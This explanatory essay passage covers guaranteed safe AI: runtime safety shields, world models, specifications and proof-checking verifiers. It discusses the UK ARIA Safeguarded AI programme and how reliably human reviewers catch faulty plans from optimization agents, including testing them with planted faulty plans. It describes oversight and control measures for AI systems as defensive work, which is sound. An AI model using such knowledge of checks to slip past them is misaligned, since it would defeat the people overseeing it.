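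*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) proposes a related design for power grids, with a safety layer between a learned controller and the network. It argues that standard reinforcement learning maximizes average reward, which provides no firm guarantee against a catastrophic action during a rare disturbance.

The method works only if the backup is safe, and a safe backup may be hard to find in planning. The plant can stop production for a week without exceeding any limit. An electricity network cannot shut down in the same way, because cutting off customers is one of the harms the backup should prevent. A company could return to last week's plan, but only if it still fits this week's orders and machines.

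### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) sets out a general, three-part version of these ideas. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then supplies an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

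The plant's yearly limit of 4,000 units of emissions gives a small example. In the world model, each unit of A adds 3 to the year's total and each unit of B adds 1. The specification requires the total to stay at or below 4,000. Let r be the allowance that remains, and let a fixed program reject any weekly plan whose emissions e are greater than r. The allowance left after an accepted plan is

r − e ≥ 0

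The allowance starts the year at 4,000, so it can never become negative, whatever plan any language model proposes in any week. This does not guarantee good planning, though. A plant that emits 90 a week will have only 40 left for week 45 and nothing for the last seven weeks of the year.

Real systems need far longer proofs, which are difficult to find. Ammann expects AI systems to find them and a small, trusted program to check them. The multipliers that confirm a linear program's best plan can likewise be checked without a search. Ammann also wants to cover uncertain outcomes, for example by proving an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing.

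### ARIA turns to cybersecurity

The Safeguarded AI programme, which Ammann directs, has £59 million from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It began in 2024 and should end in late 2027. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" AI that would produce systems with mathematical safety guarantees, and to test it in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

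ARIA has since dropped much of that plan. It cancelled an £18 million project to develop specialized machine learning because Dalrymple, who directed the programme then, expected general models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). The money went to the mathematical tools instead.

A planned second round of projects in energy, logistics and similar fields also did not go ahead. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had hoped to show a less risky way of offering powerful AI than a general chat service, but the most capable models were becoming openly available sooner than expected. Ammann adds that an international agreement requiring gatekeepers now looks less likely. The programme's applications currently focus on cybersecurity. ARIA is inviting teams to build security software with machine-checked proofs, and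 a separate team will then attack the software.

The first-round projects in energy and logistics were allowed to finish. One of them, which the University of Oxford (2025) announced in April 2025, aims to coordinate flexible electricity use in Great Britain with several learning agents. According to a University of Oxford project description, a lack of safety guarantees keeps grid operators from adopting this kind of AI. In the logistics project, the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and created artificial supply-chain data for experiments.

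Neither project appears to have published measured results from a live grid or supply chain. ARIA changed course because of the pace of AI development, not because the method had failed in these areas, but it also cancelled the round of projects that would have tested the method there on a larger scale.

### When the specification is wrong

One objection to guaranteed safe AI is that a proof is only as good as the world model and the specification. If each unit of A emits 3.5 rather than the 3 assumed in the model, the plan of 5 and 75 emits 92.5, although a valid proof puts its emissions at 90. The specification can also leave out something people care about. A weekly cap lets the plant release most of its emissions in one night, which may be what the neighbours mind most. A proof could then make a harmful plan look safer than it is.

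Ammann accepts the premise, writing that as AI systems produce more of the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She thinks people should therefore concentrate their effort there, and the programme is funding tools meant to help them find hidden assumptions and counterexamples. Other research looks at how the people affected can help choose the rules. She also proposes monitoring systems in use for signs that the world model is wrong. At the plant, an emission meter that read 92.5 when the model predicted 90 would reveal the wrong coefficient within a week, but not the missing rule about nights.

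This answer is convincing when the specification is much shorter than the system it governs and people can measure the result, as with an emission cap. It is less convincing for a school timetable that should be fair to families, because people disagree about what the specification should contain. Ammann herself leaves open how much AI can help with such work, because that depends on how reliable and well aligned the models are.

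### How well do people detect faulty plans?

Auditing a specification and approving a plan both depend on people noticing mistakes. No published study of these optimization agents appears to have measured how often planners catch them. Ye and colleagues included user review in their design but did not test it with users.

The indirect evidence on how well people catch errors is mixed. Roughly 400 of the 2,163 benchmark problems that Xiao and colleagues examined were faulty, and nobody had corrected them before publication even though the problems were tiny. In California, operators corrected the process that hid a power shortage only after it had contributed to the power cuts of August 2020. But the experts who set out to find errors in the benchmarks found hundreds. People probably detect far more faults when finding them is their main task than when they glance at a plan before approving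 it.

Review may also get worse as agents improve. Grok 4.6 delivered an infeasible plan in about 12 percent of its OR-License attempts. A manager who reviews one plan a week would see a faulty one about every two months at that rate, but only about every two years if the rate fell to 1 percent. By then she might have stopped looking closely. A company could test her reviews by occasionally planting faulty plans. If she caught 15 out of 20, it could estimate that she catches about 75 percent of faults of that kind. The planted plans would take up some of her time, and the company would need a reliable way to keep them from reaching the machines.

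Reviewing patches to the formulation is easier than reviewing whole plans. A manager can understand a patch that raises one customer's demand by 10 or removes the emission cap, but nobody can read a plan with millions of variables. Software can classify many patches by whether they tighten or loosen the formulation, apply the tightening ones automatically, and send the rest to the manager.

In the plant, the proposal to buy permits would reach the manager this way. If she approved it, the purchasing department would buy 30 permits, and an engineer would raise the validator's cap from 90 to 120 for that week. The company would then earn the extra 90, minus the cost of the manager's and the engineer's time.
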